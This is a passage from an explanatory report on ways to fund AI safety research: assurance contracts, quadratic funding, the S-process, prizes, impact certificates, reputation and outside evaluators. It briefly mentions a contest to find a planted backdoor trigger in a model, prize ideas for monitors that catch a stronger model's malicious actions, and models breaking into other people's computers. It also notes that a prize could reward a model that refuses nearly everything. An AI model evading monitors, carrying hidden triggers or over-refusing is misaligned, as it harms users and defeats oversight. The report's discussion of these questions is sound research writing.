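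Cason and colleagues calculated that the early bonus could pay for itself. If the organiser could deliver the project for 273 and keep the rest, it would earn on average 16.4 per campaign with the early bonus and 15.4 with none. The bonus on all pledges would cut its earnings to 3.1. These margins are narrow, and every project in the experiment was worth more than it cost. An organiser would pay out bonuses much more often on projects that people did not want. Success rates also tended to fall as the students gained experience, with and without bonuses.

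A newer experiment more closely resembles the contract that needs four of the five developers. Owners of separate assets chose whether to sell to a buyer who needed a certain number of assets, and an owner who held out could earn more than one who sold. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that, by the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had increased sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often the buyer got enough assets.

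There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem*, a 2023 blog post, found only four attempts to use such contracts, one of them successful. In *Dominant Assurance Contract Experiment 2*, Panickssery describes his offer to review a book if ten people sent him $20 each. If fewer did, everyone who had paid would get $25 back. Nine people sent money, so the offer cost him $45. The asteroid post asked readers for $629 to pay for a month's work on a website for such contracts. It raised nearly three times that amount, but much of the money came after Tabarrok publicised the appeal on his widely read blog.

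Some readers of the post objected that the offer of free money looks like a scam to people unfamiliar with the idea. One wondered whether American law would treat it as a security. Others predicted that traders would pledge to projects they did not want, hoping to collect the bonus when the campaign failed. A contract among five developers would avoid most of these problems, because the organiser could choose whom to invite and explain the terms to each one.

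### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding does not require an organiser to guess how much people value a project. Donors give what they like, and a common pool tops up the gifts by a formula. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed it for philanthropic or public money. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain network on which people run shared software and make payments. A project with gifts *c*₁ to *c*ₙ receives the square of the sum of their square roots:

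*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

A hundred gifts of $1 therefore bring a project $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. A single gift of $100 brings only $100, because the square root and the square cancel. A project's funding depends much more on the number of supporters than on the size of their gifts.

The reason for using square roots is that they lead selfish donors to Samuelson's condition. Let *S* be the sum of the square roots. A small extra gift from donor *i* raises the project's funding by *S*/√*c*ᵢ for each dollar given. The donor keeps giving until the last dollar brings back exactly a dollar's worth of benefit:

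*b*ᵢ′(*F*) · *S*/√*c*ᵢ = 1, so *b*ᵢ′(*F*) = √*c*ᵢ/*S*

If we add this up over all donors, the right-hand side is 1, so their combined benefit from the last dollar of funding is one dollar, equal to its cost. A donor with many fellow supporters gives little but receives a large match, which offsets the temptation to free ride.

If the five developers used the formula, each would give 4% of the total budget at the best level of research, so their gifts would cover 20% and the pool the other 80%. Quadratic funding can reveal how much research people want, but someone else has to pay for most of it. If the pool is tax money, most of the funding is coercive in the sense used here.

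*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) notes that the money needed from philanthropists grows as fast as the square of the number of contributors. Two hundred gifts of $1, for example, would bring a project $40,000, four times as much as 100 gifts. A platform with a fixed pool therefore has to shrink the matches. The argument for efficiency then no longer holds, because a gift to one project also takes matching money away from others.

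The formula also assumes that each donor is a separate person acting alone. Someone with $100 can open 100 accounts and give $1 from each, which raises the project's funding from $100 to $10,000. If he runs the project himself, he gains $9,900 from the matching pool. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Checking identities stops fake accounts but not a donor who pays 99 real people to give a dollar each.

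### Gitcoin's funding rounds

Gitcoin, a funding platform for open-source software, has used quadratic funding more than almost anyone else. Its 24th round, GG24, ran in October and November 2025. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* covers the two parts of the round that another platform, Giveth, operated. In these, 1,286 people donated $36,657 to 64 software projects, and the average donation was about $12. A matching pool of $300,000 added about eight dollars for every dollar donated.

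Gitcoin has built several defences against fake accounts. According to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, donors to these projects had to pass an identity check called Passport, which scores an account on evidence that a real person controls it. Only donations above $1 earned a match. Gitcoin also used cluster matching, which reduces the match for similar donors. In the extreme case, if the formula treated 100 similar accounts as one donor, their $100 would again bring the project only $100. After the round, staff searched by hand for fake donors the checks had missed, and found that removing them made no practical difference to the results.

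Giveth's *GIV-Earth Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024) compared cluster matching with the ordinary formula in a 2024 round for environmental projects and found that 58 of 75 projects received more under cluster matching and 15 received less. The 15 may have received less without cheating, because people who work together or belong to the same community often support the same projects, and cluster matching gives those projects less too. This could be a problem for AI safety, where many donors know one another and read the same recommendations.

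Donors also tend to support work they have heard of and can understand. Gitcoin's *Mapping Problems to Capital* found that quadratic funding alone did not reliably pay for important work that had distant effects, needed a lot of coordination or was hard to explain. Much alignment theory fits that description. By its GG24 round, Gitcoin no longer relied on a single formula. It made about $1.8 million available across six areas and also used direct grants, private voting and rewards for completed work.

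### Coordination among donors and the S-process

Large donors, unlike a crowd of small ones, already intend to give, but they may duplicate one another's work or each leave a project for someone else to fund. Suppose Ana wants to support alignment theory and safety testing, while Ben wants to support safety testing and computer security. If each splits $30 million equally between their two causes, theory and security get $15 million each and testing gets $30 million. Each donor then sees $45 million go to causes they care about. If both give everything to testing, each sees $60 million go to a cause they care about. This is an improvement only if testers can use the extra money well, so donors also need to compare how quickly each cause runs out of good uses for it.

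The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with a procedure called the S-process, short for simulation process. It works as follows:

1. Organisations apply, and the fund recruits a panel of recommenders to read the applications.
2. For each application, every recommender draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be as the grant grows.
3. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money they would like each one to direct.
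4. A computer program divides the funders' money among the recommenders. It then simulates how they would spend it, a small amount at a time, on whatever each values most after counting what others have already given.
5. The recommenders discuss the simulated grants, change their curves and run the program again.
6. The funders decide how far to trust each recommender, make any final adjustments and pay the grants.

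The curves matter because a group that deserves its first $100,000 may have little use for a fifth $100,000. For example, a recommender with $300,000 to direct might rate the first dollar to a theory group at 10 points, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $400,000. She might rate the first dollar to a testing group at 5 points, with the value falling steadily to zero at $200,000. The program gives the theory group the first $200,000, after which its next dollar is also worth 5 points. It then divides the remaining $100,000 equally, so the theory group gets $250,000 in total and the testing group gets $50,000.

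An application can succeed when only one recommender values it highly. This helps unusual research that a committee might reject, but also makes it easier for one person's mistake to get a project funded. A recommender who expects a colleague to fund a popular organisation can also understate its value and save his share of the money for something else. Repeated discussion makes this harder to hide, and recommenders have less to gain from doing this than donors would, because they are spending other people's money.

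Of these mechanisms, only the S-process has a substantial record of funding AI safety, though it does not make free riders pay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses it to allocate grants, with $20–40 million planned for 2026, including some for other catastrophic risks. The two GG24 rounds paid for software tools and infrastructure, and the small contracts with refund bonuses described above were for projects such as a book review and a website.

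Developers have pooled money for safety research in the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund, where each could decide how much to give. A contract with a threshold would work best for them on something like the test suite, which has a known cost and a handful of likely buyers. The organiser could discourage refusal by giving only the buyers access for the first year, and then publish the tests for everyone.

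## Paying for results: prizes, purchase commitments and impact certificates

Much safety research is less predictable than building a shared test suite, where the organiser knows roughly what the work will cost and who can do it. A donor who makes a grant pays for effort, and loses the money if the effort fails. Promising to pay for a result instead moves that risk to the researchers, or to investors who back them.

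### When a funder can pay for results

Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that rewards for results suit problems where the funder cannot predict who will succeed but can easily check a solution. Checking a mathematical proof is far easier than finding one, whereas judging a policy proposal can be harder than writing it. Publicity also helps, because researchers will work for the reputation of winning as well as the money.

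The researchers must also be able to bear the risk of not being paid. Suppose a team has to spend $150,000 for a one-in-five chance of winning. A $750,000 prize covers that cost on average, but a team without savings cannot start, and a cautious one will want a larger prize. If the funder gives each team $100,000 upfront, a $250,000 prize covers the remaining $50,000 on average. With five such teams and one winner, the funder spends $750,000 either way. But paying upfront requires the funder to choose the teams in advance, which a prize is meant to avoid.

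Paying later also lets the funder invest the money in the meantime. Delaney thinks this could more than double what AI donors can pay out, if their investments grow quickly. A reader replied that this helps only if the funder expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher will value £2 million next year no more than £1 million today.

### Prizes

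The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams entered and together spent about $100 million. SpaceShipOne won in October 2004. Its backer, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had spent about $25 million, so the prize money alone cannot explain the effort. Prestige and the hope of a space tourism business probably mattered more. The result was easy to verify, since anyone with the tracking data could tell whether the craft had reached the required height.

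AI safety contests have been much smaller, and their organisers have struggled to define success. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered up to $50,000 for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report information it holds even when people cannot check the answer. In the Center's main example, an AI system guards a diamond and a thief tampers with the camera. The system may have detected that the diamond is gone while the diamond's owner still sees it on the screen. The Center could not describe a correct solution in advance, so it tested each proposed training method by looking for a counterexample, a case where the method would train the system to report what the owner would believe.

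The Center received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 awards of $1,000, a total of $274,000. The contest got people to work on the problem, but nobody solved it. Some entries contained ideas that were new to the Center, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran in 2022, offered $250,000 in all, with a top prize of $100,000, for tasks at which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The judges awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each and no first or second prizes, so most of the money stayed unspent. A grant programme would have spent its budget before anyone knew how good the results were.

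The SafeBench competition, run by the Center for AI Safety with money from Schmidt Sciences, paid $250,000 for new tests of AI risk. In April 2025 it gave three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, won one of the top prizes. The American and British government AI institutes had already used it in 2024 to test one of Anthropic's models. The judges had clearly picked something useful, but its developers might well have built it without a prize.

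Answers were easier to check in a later contest. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could find the hidden trigger in a model. The organisers had planted the trigger themselves, so they knew the correct answer. Finding a fault that nobody planted is harder, and the judges would have no known answer to check entries against.

Delaney doubts that anyone could specify a solution to alignment well enough for a technical prize. A panel of experts could judge entries instead, but entrants may then work on what will impress the panel. Delaney is more hopeful about prizes for AI control, which means limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model can do. A contest might require a monitor, built on a weak model, to catch a stronger model's malicious actions with a specified reliability, using a fixed amount of computing power.

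### Frontier's carbon removal purchases

A prize usually rewards the first success. In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that does not yet exist or is still too expensive, which gives suppliers a reason to build it and then produce it in quantity.

The largest private example is Frontier, a coalition of companies that have promised to buy permanent removal of carbon dioxide from the air. It has no connection with the Frontier Model Forum. ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments* reports that Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched it in 2022 with $925 million. In June 2026 a group of buyers that included Anthropic added $915 million. The buyers earn no financial return, according to Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal*.

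Frontier uses two kinds of contract. In a prepurchase, it pays a young company roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million before the company has removed any carbon. In an offtake agreement, it commits roughly $10 million to $50 million to a more mature supplier at an agreed price per ton, and pays only once the supplier delivers. Prepurchases are therefore closer to grants, and they go to the companies least able to wait for payment.

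The Californian start-up Arbor has a $41 million offtake agreement with Frontier for 116,000 tons of carbon removal, or about $353 a ton, according to Latitude Media's *Frontier just backed a startup pitching CDR plus energy to data centers*. Arbor expects to open its plant in 2028 and remove the carbon over two years. The contract helps to fund the plant, although Frontier does not have to pay if Arbor fails to remove the carbon.

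| Stage | Amount by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pledged | $1.8 billion |
| Contracted | $679 million for about 1.84 million tons |
| Delivered | About 92,000 tons |

Based on figures from Frontier's *Progress* page, suppliers have delivered 5% of the tons contracted, and the average contract price is about $370 a ton. Most large plants are still to come, so it is too early to tell whether the scheme works at removing carbon.

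Frontier has been better at finding suppliers that had no other buyer. Its *Annual update 2024* (2025) reports that its members were the first customers of 26 of the 33 companies from which they had made prepurchases, and the first to sign an offtake agreement with nine of the 11 companies that had one. This makes it unlikely that the money merely displaced another buyer's, although the companies might have survived without Frontier.

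### What a buyer of AI safety could order

Frontier can write contracts for carbon removal because a ton of carbon dioxide is the same whoever removes it, and an inspector can estimate how much a facility has stored. AI safety has no equivalent unit. A buyer cannot order a one-percentage-point fall in the chance of catastrophe, because nobody could measure whether it had happened. A buyer can easily pay for hours of testing, but that rewards effort rather than results.

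Delaney's best candidate is hardware that lets a data centre run existing models (inference) but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed fitting such hardware to existing data centres. Donors might promise to buy the first 10,000 devices at $5,000 each, for a total of $50 million. The contract could limit how much each device slows the data centre and require the device to withstand several months of attempts by hired experts to defeat it.

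Unlike removed carbon, which helps the climate whoever pays for it, a device protects people only if developers install it. The donors could pay only for installed devices, but developers would still have to agree to install them. The purchase commitment can lower the cost of restraint and show that the devices work without giving any developer a reason to want them.

### An impact certificate from issue to sale

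Prizes and purchase commitments both require the funder to describe the result in advance, at least roughly. Retroactive funders instead pay for work that has already turned out well. Researchers still need money while they work, and they can raise it by selling impact certificates. A certificate is a share in the credit for a project, and its holder receives what later buyers pay for that credit.

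The blog Astral Codex Ten, written by Scott Alexander, tried this in 2023 with Manifund, a non-profit that runs a funding website. The projects concerned forecasting, and one of them was Manifolio, a tool that calculates how much to stake on a prediction market. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* gives the figures:

1. William Howard proposed the tool and kept 25% of the certificate. Six investors bought the other 75% for $4,000.
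2. Howard built the tool. If it had failed, the investors would have lost their money.
3. After about six months, five judges valued the project. Their median figure would have left the investors with a loss, but the final buyers liked the tool and raised their offer to $9,200.
4. The investors received $6,900 for their 75% and Howard received $2,300 for his 25%.

The investors made a profit of $2,900, or 73%. One investor, Austin Chen of Manifund, was also a judge and a final buyer. Alexander allowed this because it was a trial and because Chen was giving away more money than he made. In a market with large sums at stake, holding all three roles would be a serious conflict of interest.

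### Trials of retroactive funding

Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects in the 2023 trial, and the buyers paid out about $31,000. Only three projects made a profit, two of them because the buyers had raised their offers. The certificate for a course at the University of Maryland performed best, rising from $300 to $7,500. The teacher had sold the whole certificate, so the investor received all the gain.

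The investors were supposed to spot good projects that a grantmaker would miss, but they did not do this well. They put $8,000 into a project that the judges had not particularly wanted, and nothing into a news site that the judges later valued at $6,000. The judges also disagreed. One valued a project in India at $50,000, while the median valuation was $1,000. When judges disagree this much, an investor's return depends partly on who is on the panel.

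A second market opened in 2024 for projects that had not received one of Astral Codex Ten's ordinary grants. Its five prospective buyers included two funders of AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. According to the blog, American securities law was an obstacle to a cash market open to everyone, so investors would receive their profits as money to give to other charities. Manifund reports that 12 projects raised about $50,000, compared with $1.35 million in direct grants. About $17,000 of the $50,000 came from volunteers investing small budgets that a donor had given them.

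The buyers had promised to judge finished projects by the standard they used for new applications. When Astral Codex Ten published *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander had not yet dealt with the certificates. In another post there, *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, he admitted that the promised standard was underspecified, because a finished project has a record that a new application lacks. This meant nobody knew how to price the certificates that investors had already bought.

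AI Safety Impact Markets, a separate company, could not find final buyers after FTX collapsed. By 2023 it was instead scoring donors on how early and how much they had given to projects that later did well, so that other donors could follow the highest scorers. It had 46 projects, and 38 interested donors with combined budgets of $391,000. Its co-founder guessed that a tenth of that money would be donated, or about $850 per project, and acknowledged that this was too little to persuade researchers even to collect better evidence of their results.

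Optimism, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, has paid out far more. Its first retroactive round, in 2021, gave $1 million to 58 projects that had helped the network or the software around it. Its third, which ended in January 2024, gave 501 projects 30 million of the network's tokens, then worth nearly $100 million. For that round, fewer than 150 voters had to assess more than 600 applications. In the next round, voters chose which measures of use should count, and a formula divided the money based on those measures.

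Optimism collects fees when people use its network, so it earns more when software attracts users, and it can count those users. No buyer of alignment research earns money from the work in this way or can measure its results as easily.

### Gaming, secrecy and limited losses

Paying people according to a measure gives them a reason to raise it without improving what it stands for. A prize for the model that refuses the most harmful requests, for example, could go to one that refuses nearly everything. Organisers can also test for usefulness and keep some of the test questions secret, but this works only for faults they have thought of. A reader of AI Safety Impact Markets' plans argued that evaluators of technical research lack reliable feedback on which work will matter, so paying for early, visible success may draw researchers away from riskier and more important questions. The co-founder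 replied that other funders also rely on visible results, and that most of his applicants would otherwise leave the field.

Prizes also give rivals a reason to hide their partial results, so several teams may repeat the same work. Delaney proposes paying for intermediate findings, including instructive failures, if the team shares them. The Vesuvius Challenge, a privately funded contest to read carbonised Roman scrolls, took this approach throughout 2023, paying small prizes for open-source tools. The winners of its $700,000 grand prize built on tools that other entrants had published. Such sharing is harder to arrange in AI safety when the partial result is dangerous, such as a new way to make a model help an attacker.

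Investors in certificates might capture most of the benefit from good projects. If a project costs $10,000 and a fund values its success at $100,000, an ordinary grant gets the fund $100,000 of value for $10,000. If an investor pays first and the fund later buys the certificate at its full value, the fund gains nothing. Manifund planned a different price for the 2024 market. A fund that would have given $20,000 to a proposal with a 50% chance of success would pay $40,000 if it succeeded, so on average the fund would spend no more than on grants. Investors would then make no profit on average unless they could predict which projects would succeed better than the fund could.

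The incentives are worse when a project could do great harm. Suppose a $100,000 project has a one-in-five chance of a success worth $1 million to the final buyers, and an equal chance of helping criminals do $5 million of damage. The certificate will sell for $200,000 on average, so an investor who pays $100,000 for it expects to double the money. The investor can lose at most $100,000, even if the damage occurs. Counting both the damage and the project's cost, the expected net loss to society is $900,000.

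Final buyers could refuse to pay for any project that was reckless at the outset, even if it ended well. But they would have to judge the original risk after seeing the project succeed, when risk is easy to underrate, and investors would have to believe that buyers would stick to the rule. Defenders of certificates point out that ordinary grantees don't pay for the harm they cause either, and that a worthless certificate at least leaves a public record of failure. However, a grantmaker who fears harm can turn a project down, while a market lets it go ahead if even one investor is willing to pay. A market can therefore fund projects that every grantmaker has rejected, sometimes for good reason.

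### Repaying early donors

Manifund's retrospective, *What happened to impact markets* (2026), concludes that small trials were not worth the complication, because good investors were scarce and coordinating them was expensive. It still describes impact markets as the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. For now, it suggests that more charitable founders set up ordinary companies, which can sell shares to early backers and take prize money as revenue. One reader objected in a comment that most of the work would have happened anyway, and that researchers have little incentive if payment is uncertain.

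Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) illustrates what AI safety certificates might have earned. In 2023 donors using the site gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million, which is about 53 times the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the donors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had spent on its whole programme of this kind.

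The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The stake would be worth about $5.2 million if the estimate counted only the $108 million of Resolution's grant that is certain. More importantly, the size of a grant shows what a donor will pay for future work, and is a poor measure of how much safety the earlier research produced.

A reader of that post proposed a simpler arrangement. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and a large one later gives it $500,000, the project would use $50,000 of the second grant to repay the small funder. This would give small donors a reason to fund the projects they now leave to larger ones, and to do it sooner. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already makes similar "speculation grants".

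## Reputation, prestige and professional norms

People who use a published safety method seldom pay the researcher who developed it. The researcher's reward is credit from colleagues, which later brings jobs, grants and invitations. Companies also want a good reputation, because it helps them hire staff and win customers. Reputation can motivate some safety work that buyers and donors neglect, if the people whose opinion matters to researchers and companies can see the work and care about it.

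### Credit for publishing first

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton described how scientists credit a finding to whoever publishes it first. This gives them a reason to share their discoveries, since someone else may get the credit if they keep them secret. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) why this is a sensible way to reward people for producing a public good. Nobody can tell how hard a scientist is thinking, but colleagues can judge what she publishes. They have little reason to reward the second person to find the same thing, because the public already has it. Since most scientists usually fail to publish first, universities also pay them a salary for teaching.

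Dasgupta and David contrasted this with industrial research, where similar people do similar work but keep their results secret so that their employer can profit from them. Researchers at AI developers work under both sets of rules. A developer that bans publication will struggle to hire people who care about their standing, but publishing everything helps its rivals. Developers usually compromise by publishing work with little commercial value, which includes a good deal of safety research.

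Credit for being first encourages work on best-shot goods, where one success is enough, such as a new alignment method. It does much less for goods that need many contributions. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 experiments. Those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, mainly because researchers had not written up the null results. Replication is also neglected. When a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies in 2015, only 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97% of the originals.

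Safety research has the same problem. Suppose four teams each spend six months on the same method of detecting deception, and it fails every time. If the first team had published its failure, the other three could each have saved six months. But a failed method makes a dull paper, and so does a check of whether another team's monitor still works on newer models. Keeping a free testing tool up to date may not produce a paper at all.

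Some journals now accept studies for publication before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) that 44% of such papers in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. AI conferences could do the same for replications of important safety experiments.

### Punishment and reputation in the laboratory

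People can also use esteem to discipline one another. In the experiments described earlier, giving usually fell over successive rounds. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter changed the game in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). They put 240 students in groups of four and gave each 20 money units per round. Each unit a student contributed returned 0.4 units to every member of the group, as in the example of the five developers. In some rounds, students could then see what the others had given and pay one unit to reduce another member's earnings by three. Nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not gain if a free rider later gave more.

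| Contribution in the last round | With punishment | Without punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Most common extreme | 39% gave all 20 units | 59% gave nothing |
| Wider group | 78% gave 15 or more | 76% gave 5 or less |

A student gains 12 units by keeping all 20, and the other three can cancel that gain by spending four units between them. Each would prefer the others to spend the four units, so punishment is itself a public good. Even so, 84% of the students punished someone at least once. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders.

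People sometimes punish generous contributors as well as free riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In Boston, students rarely punished anyone who had given more than they had, and contributions averaged 18 of 20 tokens. In Athens, where students punished generous players much more often, the average was 5.7. Some of the students who did this were probably taking revenge on players they suspected of having punished them.

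Critics of AI companies can mistakenly discourage disclosure. A developer that searches its records and reports that its models broke into other people's computers will get bad headlines, while a rival that never looked gets none. If the public punishes disclosure more than silence, concern for reputation will discourage developers from investigating and reporting such incidents, when it should encourage them to do so.

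Withholding help is a cheaper sanction. Manfred Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck tested it in *Reputation Helps Solve the 'Tragedy of the Commons'* (2002) with groups of six students, who alternated between contributing to a shared pool and deciding whether to give money to another member, who could not repay the donor directly. Everyone could see the others' records. Students who had given nothing to the pool received less help, and those who refused to help them saved money. Contributions to the pool stayed high while the students expected more rounds of helping, but dropped quickly to zero when they did not.

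A developer has reason to fear a bad reputation if it will need researchers, partners and customers next year and they know how it has behaved. It has less to fear if it expects a breakthrough to make it so powerful that it will no longer need their goodwill.

### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and 1975

The best-known case of scientists agreeing to hold back research comes from biology. In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or DNA from tumour viruses.

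About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and to keep deferring the riskiest experiments. No confirmed breach of the pause is known.

Several conditions made restraint easier than it would be in AI. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the people asking them to wait included some of the most respected biologists in the world. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment. A laboratory that obeyed it did not expect to lose credit for a discovery, because its rivals were waiting too. Funders were also ready to enforce the safety rules that resulted. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made compliance a condition of its grants, so a laboratory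 that ignored the rules risked its funding as well as its reputation.

Commercial competition soon tested those rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the insulin gene, which was valuable to drug companies. The team used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. Private companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the rules. The organisers of Asilomar had also kept deliberate misuse, one of the main dangers in AI, off the agenda.

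### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried to start a norm of caution on its own in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, and feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version and held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August. When it released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

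Other people could build the model too. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built one but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI. Leahy accepted the norm, but this kind of restraint is a weakest-link good, so one release was enough to undo it.

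Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to attract attention. Delaying the model's full release brought OpenAI a lot of publicity, but it also gave researchers time to study how well people and software could recognise the model's writing. It is not known how far other developers followed this example. From 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 without letting customers download it, which made misuse easier to control and protected OpenAI's income.

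### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, grades developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, with a cut-off of 3 June. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades but did not publish the individual ones.

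| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

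Small changes in grade mean little, since OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points. The last column grades companies' plans for keeping control of systems that could threaten humanity. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible grades for these plans in the previous edition. All three got an F in July.

The Institute hopes that comparing companies in public will create "reputational pressure", but there is little evidence that it does. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. However, the Institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It does not claim that any of them acted because of a grade.

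The questionnaire at least gives companies a chance to disclose information. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published OpenAI's answers to an earlier one, in which it named five outside organisations that had tested its o3 model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best July grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety. This could be because companies improve whatever is easiest to show, or because nobody yet knows how to control very capable systems, in which case a low safety grade need not reflect a lack of effort.

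### Resignations and criticism from staff

Employees know more about a developer than outside graders do, and a resignation is more convincing when the person gives something up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former staff from them and said it would not take back their shares.

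Kokotajlo's case produced a clear change because he objected to a contract that the company could drop. More general warnings are harder to act on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter saying that "the world is in peril". Neither asked for a specific change that an outsider could later check. When a careful employee leaves, the company's next internal decision may also be less careful.

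Staff can also criticise a rival. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks), researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic objected in public. xAI published a card in August, but the criticism may not have been the cause, because xAI had by then also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI.

Companies can make it harder for employees to speak out. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

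### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In a September 2026 essay on slowing AI progress, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to a developer should do this job.

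On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, which had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both developers had first sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that is checking Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

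OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing an AI safety agreement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. The table compares the terms.

| Evaluator | Task and length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
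| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their developers' control; four months | OpenAI can withhold information and pre-approves staff for interviews |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
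| Goodfire at OpenAI | Finding faults in models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish |

Critics said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argued in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a company should not have the final say on much of what an independent investigator examines.

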